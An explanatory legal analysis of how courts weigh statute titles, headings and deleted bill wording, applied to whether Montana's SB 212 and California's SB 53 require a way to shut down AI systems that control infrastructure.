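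In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a divided Supreme Court relied partly on a section's heading to read a law narrowly. John Yates, a fisherman, had undersized fish thrown overboard to avoid a fine. Prosecutors used a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. A fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, but five justices ruled for Yates. They thought the phrase had a narrower meaning because it followed "record" and "document" in a law passed in response to the Enron accounting scandal, and because the section's heading mentions only "records".

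Kagan (2015), writing for the four dissenters in *Yates v. United States*, said she knew of no other case in which the Court had begun with a law's title or used one to override clear terms. She also pointed out that the heading left out concealing evidence, which the text plainly banned. That is a strong reply, since a heading that omits some of the banned acts may well omit some of the objects the law covers.

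A title had the most influence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). A New York church had hired a rector from England. An 1885 law banned helping foreigners to immigrate under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", with exceptions for actors, singers and some others, but none for clergy. The Court found no ambiguity in the wording and conceded that it covered the contract, but still ruled for the church. The title mentioned only "labor", which the Court took to mean manual work, and the law's history showed that Congress had been worried about cheap unskilled workers. The Court also argued at length that Americans were a religious people.

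*Holy Trinity* is hard to reconcile with *Yeskey*, but a lawyer with little support in a statute's text might still cite it. It would not help a lawyer argue that a law imposes a shutdown duty missing from its text, because the Court in *Holy Trinity* used the title to narrow a broad prohibition and said that a title could not "add to or take from the body of the statute".

### A "bill of rights" that created no enforceable rights

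The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981) is the closest precedent for an act whose name suggests more than its text requires. The case concerned the Developmentally Disabled Assistance and Bill of Rights Act of 1975, which gave states money for services. One section declared that people with developmental disabilities "have a right to appropriate treatment", in the setting that least restricted their liberty. Residents of Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution, had sued over conditions there without relying on the act. The appeals court raised the act on its own and ruled that it gave them an enforceable right to such treatment.

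The Supreme Court reversed. The section was written as congressional "findings", which the Court considered "too thin a reed" to support duties for the states. Elsewhere in the act, Congress had set explicit conditions for receiving the money, so it knew how to impose a duty when it wanted to. The residents also relied on the title of that part of the act, which referred to establishing and protecting their rights. The Court replied that a title "cannot enlarge or confer powers".

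Deleted wording supported the same conclusion. The Senate's bill had contained more than 400 pages of detailed standards and would have cut off federal funds to states that failed to meet them. A conference committee replaced the standards with the general findings and dropped the penalty. The Court reasoned that by removing the penalty, Congress had made clear that it meant to encourage the states rather than bind them.

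*Pennhurst* is only a partial guide to AI laws. The case concerned a grant program, and the Court required Congress to state any conditions on the money unambiguously so that states could decide whether to accept it. A rule for private companies involves no such bargain. The decision also left open whether the residents could enforce other sections of the act. But the Court's point about titles did not depend on the grant program. If Congress removed every duty from the pending AI Kill Switch Act and kept the name, the name would not require anyone to install a switch.

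### What courts infer from deleted words

The Court's inference from the Senate's abandoned standards is often called the rejected-proposal rule. Under this rule, lawmakers who delete wording from a bill presumably did not intend the law to have the effect that wording would have had.

The rule can make a law broader or narrower, depending on what lawmakers deleted. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether a man convicted of racketeering must forfeit the insurance money he collected after an arson ring burned his building. The statute required forfeiture of "any interest" he had acquired through the crime. An early version of the bill covered only an interest "in the enterprise", meaning the criminal organization. Congress had deleted that limit, so the Court presumed that Congress did not intend it and ruled that the man had to forfeit the money.

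In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the government argued that an asylum seeker must show that persecution was more likely than not, although the statute required only a "well-founded fear". The Senate's bill would have tied asylum to the stricter test, but Congress chose the House's wording. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument, reasoning in part that Congress does not silently enact language that it has "earlier discarded in favor of other language".

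A California appeals court held in *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965) that when lawmakers reject a specific provision in a bill as introduced, the rejection is "most persuasive" evidence that the act does not include it.

That rule would matter if California's attorney general argued that SB 53 requires more than it says. The act makes large developers describe their approach to using outside assessors. It would be difficult to read this as a duty to hire an auditor, because the bill briefly contained that duty in the summer of 2025 and lawmakers removed it. *Rich* does not fit exactly, because the audit clause was not in the bill as introduced, but its reasoning applies just as well to a clause that lawmakers added and then removed. A committee analysis also lists the removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns, so it is very unlikely to have been an accident.

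The shutdown duty was in a separate bill, SB 1047, which both chambers passed and the governor vetoed. Its absence from SB 53 therefore does not show that the Legislature rejected it. California courts give little weight to bills that never became law. But to enforce a shutdown duty under SB 53, an official would still need to find one in its text.

#### Reasons to distrust the inference

Lawmakers may delete a clause because they think it is redundant, badly drafted or better suited to another bill, or to win one vote. If they deleted it because they thought the remaining text already covered the point, the rejected-proposal rule leads courts to the opposite of what they intended.

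In *Mead Corp. v. Tilley* (1989), a pension case, the Supreme Court refused to give decisive weight to the unexplained disappearance of one word from a bill, calling such changes "mute intermediate legislative maneuvers". The defendant in *Almendarez-Torres* could point to a deletion from the statute itself. In 1990, Congress had removed the words "shall be guilty of a felony" from the basic offense, which made the two subsections look more alike, as if each defined a crime. The Court found that the deletion only simplified the wording, because Congress had simplified many penalties in the same act.

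Lawmakers can also leave words in place for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The Senate committee in *Holy Trinity* said it would have preferred "manual labor" to "labor and service", but it proposed no amendment because it wanted the bill to pass before the session ended.

Textualists, who believe judges should follow the enacted words and not lawmakers' unwritten intentions, object to relying on deleted wording because only the final text goes through both chambers and to the governor or president. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result in *Cardoza-Fonseca* but objected to the Court's long review of legislative history when the act's words were already clear. In a 2006 dissent he argued that a bill's drafting history was no more reliable than any other legislative history.

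In Montana, a Senate committee of 13 members approved the amendment that removed the shutdown clause before the bill reached the House. Many representatives may never have known about the clause, so it is a stretch to say that the whole legislature considered and rejected it.

Many textualists accept one kind of history, the text of earlier laws that a statute amended or repealed. For them, New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act would be stronger evidence than Montana's deletion. Governor Hochul signed the June 2025 text, including its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, and the legislature then replaced it with a second law. A judge who ignored committee drafts could still compare the two acts and conclude that the ban was gone.

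### Montana and California rules for judges

Section 1-2-101 of Montana's code requires a judge interpreting a statute to declare what it contains "in terms or in substance", and "not to insert what has been omitted". California's Code of Civil Procedure has nearly the same sentence. The parties may still disagree about what a law contains in substance, but the rule makes it very hard for a judge to justify adding a duty that appears nowhere in the text.

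Montana courts look first at the words of a statute and stop there if the meaning is plain. If the meaning is unclear, they may consult the enacting title. The Montana Supreme Court treated a title as evidence of legislative intent in *Department of Revenue v. Puget Sound Power & Light* (1978). This use of a title is separate from the constitutional rule that a title must clearly express a bill's subject, although one title can raise both issues.

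Section headings have less authority. Under Montana's code, these headings, called catchlines, are for convenience and are not part of the legislative text. This matters little for SB 212, because the infrastructure section's heading in the Montana Code Annotated does not mention shutdown.

California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53, similarly provides that headings do not affect the meaning of its provisions. But California courts have treated headings differently in different codes. In *People v. Hull* (1991), a case about the Code of Civil Procedure, the California Supreme Court gave section headings considerable weight. A lawyer has to check which code a law is in before relying on its heading.

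### Does SB 212 require a way to switch off the AI?

None of these cases concerned an AI law, so applying them to SB 212 takes some guesswork. In the water plant example, the AI has added too much chlorine, staff had no way to take it off the controls, and a resident has become ill. The act has no penalty or enforcement agency, so the resident sues for negligence, arguing that the company broke a duty under SB 212 to have a shutdown capability. The example assumes that the system counts as "critical" AI and that the company wrote a policy.

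Section 4 requires the company to "develop a risk management policy" that is "reasonable" and considers recognized guidance. The resident's best argument is that no policy for dosing drinking water is reasonable unless someone can stop the machine. A judge might agree, but that would establish at most a duty to write a better policy, not a duty to install a switch.

The resident could also cite the act's preamble, in which the Montana Legislature noted industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". That concern helps explain why lawmakers wanted section 4, but the preamble, like the findings in *Pennhurst*, imposes no duties. Because a statute bars judges from inserting omitted words, most would probably rule for the company on this point without looking further.

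If the judge did continue, the enacting title would help the company because it contains the words "requiring a risk management policy". The title is slightly broader than section 4 in one respect, since it refers to facilities controlled by "an artificial intelligence system" and omits the word "critical". A resident harmed by a system that was not "critical" might try to use that difference to extend section 4. The attempt would fail under the ordinary rule, because "critical" is a defined term in the text and a title need not repeat every limit.

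The only label in the resident's favor is the bill caption, which LegiScan reproduces. Montana's legislators did not enact the caption, which is a line in a tracking system. In the Supreme Court cases above, the disputed titles and headings were part of the acts that Congress passed.

A judge who looked at the caption anyway would find that it described the January bill and that nobody had updated it. The caption would therefore fail the check for mistaken drafting in *Almendarez-Torres*. It might even help the company, as further evidence that the bill once dealt with shutdowns and later did not.

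The company would then show the judge the committee amendment, which replaced the shutdown duty with a policy duty and changed the enacting title, the section heading and the list of compelling interests to match. The change closely resembles *Cardoza-Fonseca*, where Congress had chosen one wording over another.

The resident could answer that nobody recorded a reason for the amendment, and that the committee may have assumed any reasonable policy would include a way to stop the AI. The missing explanation weakens the company's argument. But the committee also removed the duties to implement the policy, review it every year and test it, and its members are unlikely to have thought the word "reasonable" covered all of those.

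The resident would very likely lose on the statute whichever approach the judge took. A textualist would ignore both the caption and the deletion and find no shutdown duty in the text. A judge who gave weight to the bill's history would find that it favored the company.

The resident could still try to prove ordinary negligence, because lawmakers did not declare it safe to run a water plant without a switch when they decided not to require one.

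### If the title were out of date and the text unclear

The resident would have a better case if section 4 required the operator to "maintain appropriate controls over the system" and the committee had forgotten to change the enacting title from "requiring shutdown capabilities". "Controls" could mean a physical means of taking over the plant, or management procedures such as approvals and record-keeping.

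The judge could now properly consult the title, because it would help clarify the ambiguous word "controls". The resident would argue that a capability is something a company has, not something it writes down, so "controls" must include a working way to stop the AI. Unlike a caption, the title would have been in front of legislators in both chambers when they voted.

The company would answer that the title was left over from an earlier draft. If the committee had deleted an express requirement for a shutdown capability, the unchanged title would look like an oversight, and a judge might give it little weight. If the wording had never changed, the company would have no deletion to cite, and the title would be the best available evidence of what "controls" meant.

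| Text of section 4 | Enacting title | Shutdown clause deleted earlier? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "develop a risk management policy" | Policy | Yes | No shutdown duty (the actual law) |
| "develop a risk management policy" | Shutdown | Yes | No shutdown duty, because the text is clear |
| "maintain appropriate controls" | Policy | Yes | Probably no shutdown duty |
| "maintain appropriate controls" | Shutdown | Yes | Uncertain, with a slight advantage to the company |
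| "maintain appropriate controls" | Shutdown | No | Probably a shutdown duty |

The resident might add that judges should prefer a reading that keeps a law constitutional, and that Montana's constitution requires a clear title. The Supreme Court noted in *Yeskey* that this preference applies only when a text has two possible readings, as this one would. But the argument is weak because a title that mentions too much seldom violates the clear-title rule, so the judge would have little need to choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem.

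### The deletion and a later county rule

Suppose, as in the earlier example, a company uses the act to challenge a county's order to keep manual controls at AI-run water plants. The company would cite the rejected-proposal rule, because the committee removed human control from the list of compelling interests.

The county could cite *Russello* in reply. The same amendment deleted the requirement that a compelling interest be one "in public health or safety". If lawmakers meant each deletion to have its natural effect, this one widened the range of interests a government could rely on. It would be odd if they had also intended, without saying so, to exclude an interest as obvious as safe drinking water.

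Removing an example from an open list is also much weaker evidence than removing a duty, because the general definition can still cover what the example described. In the resident's case, no remaining general duty could cover a shutdown capability. A judge could therefore hold, without contradiction, that SB 212 does not require a shutdown switch and that a county may have a compelling reason to require one.
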